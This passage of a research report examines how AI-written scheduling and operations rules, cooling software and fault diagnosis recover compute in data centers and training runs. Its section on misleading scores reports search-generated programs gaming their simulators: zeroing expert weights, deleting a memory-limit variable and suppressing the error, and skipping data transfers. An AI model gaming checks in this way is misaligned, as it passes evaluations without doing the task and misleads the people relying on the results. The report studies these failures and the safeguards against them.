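In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to press for such connections. The alliance has 20 members, including Anthropic, and relaunches a group founded in 2014 that had become largely inactive (Harder 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). Google said it had committed to make 1 gigawatt of its demand reducible through agreements with utilities. This is about ten thousand times the power of the GPUs in Phoenix.

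Parker (2026) explains in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI Data Centers* that the alliance wants faster grid connections for sites that make verifiable commitments, whatever technology they use. A site could meet its commitment with batteries or its own generators, without slowing any jobs or using AI. Harder reports that US regulators told grid operators in June to examine new options for large flexible customers, but it was still uncertain in September whether flexible sites would get faster connections.

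### Installing more servers than the power supply allows

Operators can also get more from their existing electrical supply by installing more servers than it could feed at full load, since servers rarely all draw their maximum power at once. Engineers call this *power oversubscription*. If demand approaches the limit, a capping system slows some servers before they overload the equipment.

Google has used such systems for years. *Data Center Power Oversubscription with a Medium Voltage Power Plane* (Landhuis, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the electrical design and software of one that Google deployed. *Thunderbolt* (Li and Kodakara, 2020) describes a capping system that slows batch jobs while protecting urgent services on the same servers. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) cites a 9–25% gain in oversubscription from a Google system of this kind.

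Microsoft's Azure has a harder problem because it can't see what customers run inside their virtual machines. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes a system that predicts which machines do urgent work and how heavily customers will use them, so that Azure can slow the others. According to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers*, this raised the safe level of oversubscription from about 6% to about 12%. If Azure installed servers up to each limit, the predictions would let it fit 5.7% more servers on the same power supply (1.12 ÷ 1.06 = 1.057). That would be a larger gain in capacity than any of the cooling trials imply, though Azure may not have installed as many servers as the limit allows.

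Patel, Choukse and colleagues say in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024) that their system can let operators safely add about 30% more servers to inference clusters. Training clusters have less room for extra servers because, as *Lit Silicon* (2025) points out, training uses nearly all the power that operators set aside for it.

Meta fitted more chips into a training cluster by limiting the power of each one. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Its planners maximized:

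cluster output = number of GPUs that fit at a given power limit × speed of each GPU at that limit

Meta's engineers limited each GPU to 960 watts, 80% of its 1,200-watt maximum. If each GPU also needs 400 watts for its share of other equipment, this reduces the total per GPU from 1,600 to 1,360 watts, so 17.6% more GPUs can run on the same power supply. If each one runs 8% slower, the cluster's output still rises by about 8%. Meta used simulations to estimate the loss of speed because it had to choose the limit before the chips were widely available. This was conventional planning and didn't need AI. It works only for an operator that can get the extra GPUs. Meta's engineers say that electricity has become a tighter limit than the supply of AI chips, which contradicts most other accounts from 2026.

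Meta also adjusts the limits while jobs run. In a large training job, every chip waits for the slowest, so slowing one rack can hold up all the others. When a piece of electrical equipment nears its limit, Meta uses the same policy to lower the power of every accelerator connected to it, instead of letting each rack react separately.

### What an A/B test can and can't settle

Google's half-pool tests avoid the main weakness of before-and-after comparisons, because demand changed in the same way for both halves. Assigning servers to the halves at random would also make other differences unlikely, such as one half starting with more long-running virtual machines. Ling and colleagues don't say how they split the servers.

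Even random assignment can mislead if the halves affect each other. Suppose each half has 1,000 servers, of which 100 are empty. NILAS makes some servers in its half less likely to be chosen for new virtual machines, so Borg places them in the other half instead. The NILAS half might then have 120 empty servers and the other 80. The test would show a gain of 4 percentage points, but the whole pool would still have 200 empty servers.

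The whole-pool pilots guard against this error because they have no other half to receive the displaced machines. They showed gains of 4.9 and 6.1 points, so displacement is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But these estimates depend on a forecast of what would have happened without NILAS. The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

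Even a good test at one site is a poor predictor of results at another. NILAS's gain was four times as large in one of the half-pool tests as in another, and Ling and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences between pools in their simulations.

The savings in the controlled cooling trials are much smaller than those in Google's reports. Luo and colleagues found savings of 9% and 13%, and Lazic and colleagues found savings of about 9% of server-floor costs. Google reported 40% for DeepMind's 2016 test and about 30% for its later system. One would expect a gap in this direction if the less controlled comparisons credited the software with some effects of weather and load. But the buildings, equipment and measures also differ, so the gap doesn't prove that Google's figures are too high.

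The scheduling results show no such gap. Google reports 0.7% for AlphaEvolve's rule, which is smaller than the 3% reduction in stranded processor capacity from NILAS and within the 95% interval for that result. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and NILAS's comes from one pool while AlphaEvolve's is a fleet average. NILAS also kept most of its advantage in general use, where it raised the share of empty servers by 4 percentage points, compared with an average of 5 in the five pilots.

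## Simulation studies of AI-written operating rules

Google could run A/B tests on its schedulers because it owns the machines. Most outside researchers have no fleet to experiment on, so they use simulators to replay *traces*, which are records of real workloads. A trace lists, for example, when each job arrived, what resources it requested and how long it ran. The simulator estimates what would have happened to the same jobs under a different rule.

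Simulation also suits AlphaEvolve and similar systems, which generate more candidate rules than any operator would test on working machines. A simulator can run the old and new rules on exactly the same jobs, which an A/B test can't do.

### Four problems from *Barbarians at the Gate*

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for better solutions to eleven computer-systems problems, four of which are about when or where to run work. They mostly used OpenEvolve, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaEvolve's main ideas.

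| Problem | Baseline | What the simulator scored | Reported gain | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region | Uniform Progress, the best published rule | Cost, with every deadline met | Savings 7% higher on average, 16.7% at best | 400 rounds, 5 hours, under $20 |
| Spot instances, several regions | Uniform Progress, adapted to try regions in turn | Cost, with every deadline met | 26% lower cost | 100 rounds, 1 hour, up to $5 |
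| Placing parts of a model on GPUs | A leading AI lab's unpublished code | Evenness of load, and time to calculate the placement | Same evenness, 5 times faster | 300 rounds, 5 hours, under $10 |
| Placing several models on shared GPUs | The rule from Prism, a published system | Memory pressure on the worst-placed GPU | 18.5% better score | 70 rounds, 40 minutes, up to $5 |

*Spot instances* are cloud machines that cost 60–90% less than ordinary ones, but the provider can take them back at any time. After each interruption, a job loses time setting up a new machine. The Uniform Progress rule compares a job's progress with the steady pace it needs to meet its deadline. When the job falls behind, the rule takes any available spot instance, even one that will soon disappear, so the job can waste much of its time on setup. OpenEvolve's rule tracks how long recent spot instances have lasted. It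 waits for a stable one if the deadline allows and otherwise pays for an ordinary machine.

The third problem concerns models with many sub-networks, called *experts*, that each handle only some of the input. GPUs that hold popular experts become overloaded, so the operator copies those experts and spreads the copies across GPUs. The software must recalculate the placement as demand changes. In the fourth problem, several language models share a group of GPUs, and the score depends on each GPU's request load divided by the memory it has left for handling requests.

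None of the four results is a measured increase in computing. The spot-instance rules save a cloud customer money, although a job that wastes less time on setup also gets more done per machine. The expert-placement rule shortens the placement calculation from 19.6 to 3.7 milliseconds but leaves the load as uneven as before. If the software recalculated the placement every ten minutes and the GPUs sat idle during the calculation, the faster rule would save less than 0.003% of their time. Lower memory pressure should help GPUs respond on time, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how many more requests the GPUs could serve.

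The study's summaries sometimes differ from its detailed accounts. One table lists the model-placement result as an 18.5% cost reduction, although the improvement was in the score. The gain for spot instances in several regions appears as both 26% and 48%, and the speedup for expert placement appears as both twofold and fivefold.

### What happened when the searches were repeated

Different students ran the searches in *Barbarians at the Gate* with different settings. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three open systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) more systematically. They ran each system three times with each of two language models, for 100 rounds per run.

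On the single-region spot problem, only GEPA's rules cost less than Uniform Progress on average, by 2.5% with GPT-5 and 5.9% with Gemini 3. The rules from OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve cost 3–11% more. OpenEvolve may have needed longer, since it had found its winning rule in round 389 of the earlier search. With several regions, every combination of system and model beat the adapted baseline, but the average gain was 12–14%, about half that in the first study.

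An operator would run several searches and install the best rule, so these averages understate what it could gain, provided it compares the rules on traces not used in the searches.

### Tests on public cluster traces

The closest public counterpart to Google's work on Borg uses traces from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that pack virtual machines onto as few servers as possible. The baseline rule puts each virtual machine on the server it would leave fullest. Each search used Claude Opus 5 and had a $30 budget.

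On workloads not used in the searches, the rules from five searches needed on average 8.5% fewer servers than the Azure baseline. That is about twelve times AlphaEvolve's reported 0.7% gain at Google, but the Azure baseline is a form of best fit, a packing rule that the engineers of Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, had already improved on by 2015. Borg is also designed to meet other goals, which can prevent the tightest packing.

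The measured gain also depends on the size of the simulated cluster. *CvxCluster* (2026), a paper about a scheduling method designed by people, uses a 30-day Azure trace and 785 simulated servers, the fewest that can keep up with the jobs. The paper explains that a larger cluster would have room for almost every job, which would hide the differences between schedulers. Using the smallest possible cluster makes sense for comparing rules, but it shows the gain only for a completely full cluster.

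There appear to be no published tests of AI-written rules on Google's or Alibaba's public traces, and no outside test of the AlphaEvolve rule on any trace. Outsiders have re-tested AlphaEvolve's reported results in mathematics. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat them on five of nine problem instances. A similar test of the published scheduling formula would be easy and could show whether the formula helps on other companies' workloads, though it could not check the 0.7% figure.

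Research has also neglected some of the losses of compute that matter most for training. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), nobody has yet applied language-model agents to deciding how often to save checkpoints or to handling slow machines that hold up a whole job.

### How a good score can mislead

Most failed searches are easy to spot. For *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify failures in 420 search records. In about a third, the code crashed or ran out of time or memory, and in about half, the search stopped making progress. The remaining failures are more dangerous because the rule runs and may score well.

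Some rules exploit flaws in the simulator. In the expert-placement problem, one candidate balanced the load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The simulator accepted this until Cheng and colleagues required at least one copy of every expert. A candidate for placing models on shared GPUs deleted the variable that held the memory limit, then suppressed the resulting error. A candidate for sending data between clouds cut the cost 90% by not sending some of the data. Cheng and colleagues recommend letting the language model edit only a marked part of the program, so that it can't remove constraints elsewhere.

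A rule can also fit its test data too closely. When a search for spot-instance rules used only one pattern of availability, the resulting rule did worse on other patterns. Too much feedback can have a similar effect. Rules cut costs by 7.7% when the language model was given only the total cost after each round, by 13.0% when it was given the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it was given detailed results for every trace.

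The measured speedup can depend heavily on the baseline. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has public code for expert placement that took about 540 milliseconds to calculate a placement. OpenEvolve's rule took 3.7 milliseconds, nearly 150 times faster. The AI lab's unpublished code took 19.6 milliseconds, so OpenEvolve's rule was about five times faster than the best existing code. Researchers without access to the unpublished code would have reported the larger figure in good faith.

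Finally, a rule may do badly on something that the score doesn't measure. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, examined 30 AI-written programs for five of the problems in *Barbarians at the Gate*. They searched for valid workloads on which each program did worse than the code it replaced, and found 49 separate weaknesses: 25 cases of slow running time, 11 of excessive memory use, 7 of crashes or other outright failures, and 6 of worse solutions.

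One program for placing models on shared GPUs grew from 45 lines to 456. It tried many placements and then many swaps, so its running time rose steeply with the number of GPUs. A working cluster needs a new placement soon after demand shifts. If the calculation takes too long, the GPUs keep running with the old placement, so the better score is worth little. Another program, for placing experts, crashed when it had to place 288 copies of 8 experts, which the original code could handle.

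Zhou and colleagues then added their weakness search to the evaluator and penalized any candidate that failed it. With this penalty, the best model-placement program did no better than the human rule, whereas the ordinary search had improved the score by about 20%. In a database-scheduling problem, the gain fell from about 50% to 4%. But the expert-placement program scored higher than before, so robustness doesn't always reduce the gain. Some of the weaknesses might never matter in practice, because Zhou and colleagues searched for bad cases without measuring how common they are.

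Karimi and colleagues measured how often rules did worse than first come, first served, on a problem that used traces of requests to language models on Azure. The rule has to admit or reject each request without knowing what will come next, and its score depends on the total size of the requests it admits. Rules selected for their average score did 30% better than first come, first served on average. But they did worse on 7.5% of the request streams, mostly short ones, because they rejected small requests to save room for larger ones that never came. When the researchers instead selected rules by their results in the worst 5% of comparisons with first come, first served, the average gain fell to 12%, but the rules did worse on fewer than 0.01% of streams.

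Even for the safer rules, the score doesn't penalize rejected requests, which a real service would have to answer later or send elsewhere.

### New ideas or better settings

A search can improve a rule by finding a new method or adjusting the numbers in an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 121 searches by four open systems. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, but edits that changed a program's overall design had about 1.55 times the odds of improving the score.

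Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and used a standard optimizer to change only the numbers in them, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best one from the full search, so the later rounds of searching had achieved little that ordinary tuning couldn't. About 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

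All of these problems came from mathematics and programming contests, so the proportions may differ for operating rules. Tuning can't explain AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, which has no adjustable numbers. The best spot-instance rule combines a new idea, waiting for a stable machine, with many thresholds the search could tune. In the expert-placement problem, OpenEvolve found a zigzag pattern for spreading heavy and light experts across GPUs. The pattern was missing from DeepSeek's public code, but engineers at the AI lab had already thought of it. *Barbarians at the Gate* also covers compressing a model's weights, where Cheng and colleagues say the search only tuned the existing method.

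An operator gains the same capacity whether or not the improvement comes from tuning. But if most of it does, a conventional optimizer could probably find it with fewer resources, and the operator may have to repeat the tuning when the workload changes.

### From the simulator to a working fleet

A simulation can show that one rule beats another on particular jobs if the simulator's assumptions hold. It can also rule out bad candidates, since one valid workload that crashes a program is enough to reject it. With enough fresh workloads, it can even give a statistical guarantee. Karimi and colleagues tested each final rule on about 28,000 of them. For all five packing rules, they could say with 99% confidence that the rule beat the baseline on average, even in the worst 5% of comparisons, though this guarantee no longer holds if the workload changes.

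A replay also treats the jobs as fixed. Jobs on the same server compete for cache and memory bandwidth, so packing them more tightly can make each one run longer. A trace records running times only under the old placement, so a simulator that reuses them will miss the slowdown. Customers may also react to a new rule, for instance by requesting larger machines if their jobs slow down. Only a deployment can show these effects, or whether anyone uses the capacity that the rule frees.

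Simulators that closely match a production system can predict the average result fairly well. Google's simulator, which runs Borg's own scheduling code, predicted the average gain in the NILAS pilots to within about a percentage point, although gains in individual pools varied widely. The simulator for expert placement, by contrast, was only 168 lines long.

Cheng and colleagues suggest testing rules in stages, first with a rough cost model, then in more detailed simulators, and finally on the real system. For the four operational problems in *Barbarians at the Gate*, they report only simulator results.

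## Measurements of accelerator fleets and long training runs

Operators of accelerators can measure how much capacity they lose without a simulator, by recording what each chip is doing. Wongpanich and colleagues did this for the TPUs Google uses internally and found that scheduling wastes very little capacity. Technical reports from other companies show that long training runs can lose much more to failures and restarts. Ordinary engineering produced most of the published improvements, although language models have begun to help.

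### Scheduling in Google's TPU fleet

Google counts a training job's chip-time toward scheduling goodput only while the job has all its chips. The chips exchange results at every step, and none can start the next until the others have finished, so one missing chip stops the whole job.

When the scheduler has to make room for an urgent job, it tends to evict medium-sized jobs and leave the largest ones alone, because a job that loses thousands of chips has to wait for thousands more in the right layout and then go through a long start-up. Jobs that use only a few chips usually finish before the scheduler evicts them, and they are easy to place again if it does. Scheduling goodput is therefore highest for the largest and smallest jobs, but it exceeds 95% for every job size.

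It isn't clear what the 95% is a share of. Wongpanich and colleagues define scheduling goodput as a share of the whole fleet's chip-time, but several job sizes can't each use more than 95% of the same fleet. Each figure must therefore be a share of something smaller, probably the chip-time assigned to jobs of that size. The figures would then exclude chips not assigned to any job. However, they describe the fleet's overall scheduling goodput as close to optimal.

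If the overall figure is also above 95%, perfect scheduling would add at most 5.3% to chip-time, so an AI system that took over scheduling would have little left to recover. Wongpanich and colleagues attribute the high figures to defragmentation, which gathers scattered free chips into usable blocks, and to other scheduler improvements. Reordering the queue wouldn't add chip-time, but it might still help researchers by starting their jobs sooner, since a large job can wait for days while the fleet is almost full.

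It is harder to judge how much runtime goodput could improve, because Wongpanich and colleagues publish only relative changes and a chart of a "notional slice" of the fleet. The chart shows higher runtime goodput for training than for answering users' requests, which arrive unevenly. Actual percentages for training have to come from other companies.

### Where a training run loses time

Connecting the chips at the start of a run can alone take a long time. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which it took 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives a fuller breakdown of restart times for a model trained on 6,144 GPUs. After an interruption, the median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes: 5.5 to detect the failure, clear away the old job and schedule a new one, and 4.2 to initialize it. The chips then took a median of 34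 minutes to return to 90% of their usual speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before returning to full speed.

Chips also wait if training data arrives too slowly. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside, which builds coding models, uses a separate process to fetch the next batches while the chips work on the current one. Some problems appear only at full scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzes the training of the Solar Open model on 504 GPUs, describes a storage bottleneck that arose with about 60 machines but not in tests with two to four.

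Checkpoints involve a trade-off, since saving often interrupts training and saving rarely loses more work when something fails. The share of time lost is roughly:

share lost = C ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

C is the pause for each save, T is the time between saves, and M is the average time between failures. The second term arises because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when T = √(2CM).

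*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conventional method of saving progress stopped training for about 13 seconds per save on 16,384 GPUs. If such a job failed every three hours, the best interval between saves would be just under nine minutes, and the run would lose 4.9% of its time. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, uses its own method, which cuts the pause to 0.02 seconds by copying the data to ordinary memory, with a backup on another machine, while the chips keep calculating. Saving after every step with this method slowed training by only 0.9%, and a failure would destroy very little work.

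Large training runs can be interrupted about every three hours. Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which attributes 78% of them to hardware.

The time lost to a failure depends heavily on whether it produces an error message. Wan and colleagues found that failures with clear messages typically take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. But more than 10% of incidents on ByteDance's platform produced no clear message. A job can hang, and standard communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before reporting an error. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. In one such case, ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing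 to find the machines responsible.

During Beam's initial training, Reflection saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps, so a failure could force the run to repeat up to 250 steps. In the later reinforcement-learning stage, it saved a checkpoint every two steps.

Failures also disrupted that later stage less. About 80% of the job's resources ran copies of the model attempting tasks, and the rest updated the model from the results. When one of the machines running these copies failed, Reflection could replace it, sometimes along with its neighbors, while the rest of the job continued. About 16% of failures affected the part that updated the model and forced a full restart. As companies spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, a single broken chip will less often stop an entire job.

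### Published figures and what they count

*SIGMA* (2025) describes a Microsoft cluster with 2,144 accelerators of a new type. The table lists its result alongside those of Meta, ByteDance and Reflection.

| Run or cluster | Accelerators | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 54 days | 16,384 | Over 90% | "Effective training time" |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Productive time as a share of elapsed time |
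| Microsoft, July 2025 | 2,144 | 94.45% | Accelerator time in use as a share of all accelerator time |
| Reflection, Beam, 21.9 days | 6,144 | 77.0% | Time spent on steps kept in the final run, as a share of elapsed time |
| Reflection, Beam, last 3.4 days | 6,144 | 92.3% | Same |

These percentages aren't directly comparable across companies. ByteDance's measure leaves out the spare machines it keeps ready to replace broken ones, though a job on 1,024 machines needs only about four. Microsoft's measure counts a chip as in use even if it is repeating work lost to a failure, so it is closer to occupancy than to runtime goodput. Users of Microsoft's cluster held back another 3.37% of the accelerators as spares.

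Microsoft says that effective utilization improved by a factor of 7.9. Most of this came from putting a new cluster to use. Jobs occupied only 13% of the cluster's accelerator time in March 2025, but 85% a month later. Better reliability also helped, but the share of accelerators available for work rose only from 86% to 98% over five months.

Reflection's 77.0% does not account for the slow running after each restart, which Reflection counts as a loss of speed. Beam's chips reached 21% of their theoretical peak when running steadily but averaged 18% with the slow periods included. Multiplying 77.0% by 18/21 gives 66%, so the run did about two-thirds of the work the same chips would have done in 21.9 days at steady speed without interruptions.

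However, Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days and appears to count them as lost. Excluding them would raise 77.0% to about 83%, but would still leave about 3.3 lost days to explain. The 103 recoveries would account for only 0.7 days if each had taken the median 9.7 minutes. Repeated work and a few long outages probably caused most of the rest. Reflection mentions several power failures that made its entire fleet unusable.

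The 97% at ByteDance is also easy to misread, because *The Ghost in the Datacenter* quotes it alongside 38,236 explicit failures, which came from all 778,135 training jobs on the company's platform. The 97% comes from one 9,600-GPU run, which had 175 incidents, or about two a day, including 20 in which engineers stopped it to change the code or data.

### What ordinary engineering achieved

Beam's goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% when Reflection restarted the run for its last fifth with accumulated fixes, so the run kept 26% more training time per day. The fixes included better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and more reliable detection of hardware faults. However, the second period lasted only 3.4 days and may have been lucky. If Reflection borrowed the cluster only during the first period, that would also explain about 7 of the 19 percentage points.

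ByteDance's recovery system relies mostly on simple measures. Across 19 large training jobs, removing machines that failed a routine check resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9%. When engineers change the code, the system can update it on the machines already in use instead of requesting new ones. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, this cut the wait from 768 seconds to 65.

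Hung jobs and slow machines are harder to diagnose, because all the chips appear to slow down together. ByteDance's software records which function each process is executing and groups identical records. Most healthy machines are doing the same thing, so small groups are more likely to contain the fault. For a slowdown, the software repeats this every ten seconds for five rounds and picks the set of connected machines that stands out most often. It then removes the whole set, often eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because a more precise search would waste more GPU time by leaving thousands of GPUs idle. The method, which Wan and colleagues call data-driven, matches text and counts the matches without using a trained model. It resolved 24 incidents in two large runs.

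Few results have been published on learned failure prediction. For Solar Open, *From Detection to Recovery* compares 751 measurements around ten GPU failures and finds none that consistently stood out across failure types. A machine-learning model to give earlier warning was still in development. However, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the exclusions from jobs. An operator could act on that with a simple rule for retiring repeatedly excluded machines, and Reflection has a two-strike policy of this kind.

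Automatic restarts also have limits, because retrying a job works when the fault was temporary but can't fix a broken configuration. The Solar Open team's software retried failed jobs 73 times in 12 series of attempts, and only four series succeeded. That success rate was still 2.7 times the rate for manual recovery.

### Language models that diagnose faults

The clearest published example of using AI to reduce these losses comes from Microsoft. Its accelerators were so new that many faults had no error code or known cause. When a job slows down and no existing rule explains it, a language-model agent compares measurements across machines until it finds a machine that behaves differently. The platform then restarts the job without that machine. An agent also writes a rule for detecting the new fault, tests it on past data and adds it to the existing rules. Ordinary software can then apply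 the rule without calling a language model, as with AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule.

Microsoft's average recovery time fell from 2.52 hours in March 2025, when operators handled failures by hand, to 0.37 hours in April, when Microsoft introduced rule-based automatic detection and recovery. It then fell to 0.16 hours in July. For a job that fails once a day, the first drop would save about 9% of its time and the second about 0.9%. The monthly figures don't separate rules written by AI agents from rules written by engineers, so the 0.9% can't all be credited to AI. The agents are also likely to help less on established hardware, where engineers already know most of the faults.

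Language models also helped Microsoft find two causes of slow training. One was memory still full of data from earlier jobs, which the operating system cleared at unpredictable times. The other was Python's automatic memory clean-up, which ran at different times on different chips. Microsoft says such disruptions significantly affect training speed. The fixes were routine. Microsoft now empties the memory before each run and uses an existing option in its training software to trigger the clean-up at fixed intervals.

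In a well-run job, even a perfect AI operator that removed all the remaining losses would raise output by only 3.1% at a runtime goodput of 97%, and by 8.3% at Beam's final 92.3%. It could add more on new or unreliable hardware, or where recovery still depends on people. Reflection had two people on call throughout the Beam run, but in the reinforcement-learning stage its software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without them.

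### Laboratories' accounts of models running infrastructure

Poolside's Laguna report shows why automation should be distinguished from AI. Poolside tests each machine before use. During a run, its software detects hangs and lost machines, replaces the affected machines and resumes from the latest checkpoint. It calls an engineer only if the run fails to make progress. The software also compares copies of the model on different machines to catch silent data corruption. This check once identified a machine that had caused subtle problems in earlier runs. A custom scheduler now places jobs in under a minute, while the old one could take tens of minutes. All of this can work with fixed rules, and Poolside doesn't mention using a language model for any of it.

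Poolside separately says that it uses AI agents to monitor runs, debug problems, and design and run experiments, but it doesn't connect these agents to its automated recovery system. The report is therefore evidence that agents help operate Poolside's training runs, but the automated recovery shouldn't count as an AI result. Poolside doesn't say how much training time the agents or the recovery system saved.

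Systems built around agents also differ in whether fixed rules or an agent handles failures. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that propose and test changes to a recommendation system. When a test run fails, fixed rules sort the failure by the text of the logs, abandon the run if the error would recur, and retry it once if the fault is temporary. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), an agent reads the logs of a failed experiment and proposes a repair to the surrounding software. The repair goes through normal code review and testing before use. These checks slow the agent down, but a bad repair to shared software could break many runs.

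OpenAI makes the strongest claim about a frontier model. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the model's training run. Engineers also used GPT‑5.3‑Codex to resize GPU clusters as traffic rose and fell during the launch. OpenAI gives no figure for interruptions avoided or GPU time saved, and doesn't say whether Codex could restart the training job or only advised the people who did.

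Part of that work falls outside operations. Codex also tracked patterns in training and helped researchers understand how the new model behaved, which may improve the model without making the cluster more productive. Resizing clusters is an operational task, but it adds useful output only if the GPUs released when traffic falls are used for other work.

### Measuring while the fleet changes

Fleets and training runs don't stay the same long enough for a simple before-and-after comparison. Google's mix of TPU generations changed greatly over five years. Programs tend to run poorly on a new chip until engineers adapt them to it, and efficiency falls again near the end of the chip's life. A fleet's average goodput can therefore drop even while every part of its operations software is improving. To measure changes to its compiler, Google tracks a fixed set of the 150 workloads that use the most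 resources. Recovery software is harder to test this way because an operator can't make the same hardware fail again in the same way.

Training runs also change while they are under way. Late in ByteDance's two large runs, runtime goodput fell because the cluster became less reliable and some of the new code that engineers introduced for handling longer texts failed. Other code changes raised the chips' computing speed to 1.25 times its initial level in one run and 1.58 times in the other. Each change required an interruption, which lowered runtime goodput slightly, but the speed gains were far larger than anything better recovery could have added, because runtime goodput was already near 97%. An AI operator rewarded only for avoiding interruptions might have discouraged those changes.

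A company could compare two recovery systems within one training run by randomly assigning half the failures to the existing rules and half to an AI agent, then measuring how long training takes to return to full speed. No company is likely to train a frontier model twice for this comparison. With 103 recoveries, as in Beam's run, each system would handle about 50, enough to detect a large difference in recovery time. The experiment couldn't show whether the agent also prevented failures.

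## How recovered capacity reaches frontier training budgets

A training run that recovers faster from failures gets more done on the same chips. Most other savings reach training less directly. Electricity saved on cooling adds computing only after the operator installs more chips, and a server freed of other work may go to a cloud customer. No public source documents capacity recovered by operations software being used to train a frontier model. Four routes are plausible, and outsiders can partly check the conditions each requires.

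### Accelerator time inside a training cluster

Suppose a lab plans a 90-day run, and better recovery raises its runtime goodput by 5%. The run can do 5% more training in 90 days or finish the planned training in just under 86. Labs usually decide beforehand how much data a model will train on, so they would often finish early. The four spare days go to the cluster's next use, which may be another training run, a batch of experiments or a product.

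The evidence is strongest for this route, although people made the fixes that gave Reflection's Beam run 26% more training time per day. Microsoft's language-model agents contributed to a smaller gain, about 0.9% for a job that fails once a day.

Time recovered by better scheduling is harder for a large run to use, because the freed chips may be scattered. The operator could move small experiments onto them to clear space in the main cluster. Reinforcement learning can use scattered chips more directly, because copies of the model attempting tasks don't have to exchange results at every step. Wongpanich and colleagues also show Google's jobs moving quickly to Pathways, software that is better at running one job across many machines. This shift may make scattered chips easier to use.

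The TPUs in the study do only Google's internal work, so time recovered on them doesn't go to outside customers. But that work includes answering users' requests and bulk inference as well as training.

### Power for more accelerators

Freed electricity helps training if the site is power-limited in its hottest hours, the wiring can support another rack, the operator has chips to put in it, and the site trains models. The chip condition is hard for well-run companies to meet. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said at an investor conference in March 2026 that Google tries to have chips arrive as each data center is finished (Alphabet, 2026). An operator that manages this has no spare chips to use unexpected power, so it would have to predict the saving and order chips in advance.

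Google may be short of room in its own data centers. On Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that when customers want TPUs as infrastructure, Google increasingly looks to put them in the customers' or partners' data centers (Alphabet, 2026). That would make sense if Google had more chips than places to run them, although some customers may simply want the chips on their own premises. Ashkenazi said on the same call that the company had started building an inventory of TPU systems to sell. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's total inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later. With more power, Google could keep some of these TPUs for itself, but it would lose the sales.

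A lab that rents its chips doesn't control this route. If its provider saves power on cooling, the provider decides who gets the extra chips and at what price. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A lab that rents does keep the gains from its own recovery software, since it pays for the chips whether or not they are doing useful work.

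No operator has published a case in which cooling software freed power that new chips then used to train a frontier model. Agreements to cut power on request also add compute only if the operator gets more chips.

### Money saved and spent on chips

At a chip-limited site, better cooling saves only money, about $1 million a year in the earlier worked example. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that an older Nvidia GPU rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, $1 million rents 38 to 76 GPUs for a year, or 0.1–0.2% of the site's 40,000 chips. At a power-limited site, the same cooling improvement made room for about 650 more chips.

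The money also has to stay in the computing budget. Ashkenazi said in March that some of the savings from Alphabet's company-wide efficiency work may go to profit and some to its highest-priority areas. Alphabet might also use savings to borrow less. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, 21% more than its operations brought in. Rijo reports that it covered the gap with $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares.

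Even if the money goes to computing, the company has to find capacity to buy. Alphabet says it will keep investing as long as the returns are attractive, so supply probably limits it more than money does. It can still rent capacity from others at a high price. CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for GPUs. When analysts asked about such deals, Pichai talked mainly about supporting very large cloud customers, so this rented capacity may do little for Google's own training.

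### Servers for data preparation and simulated environments

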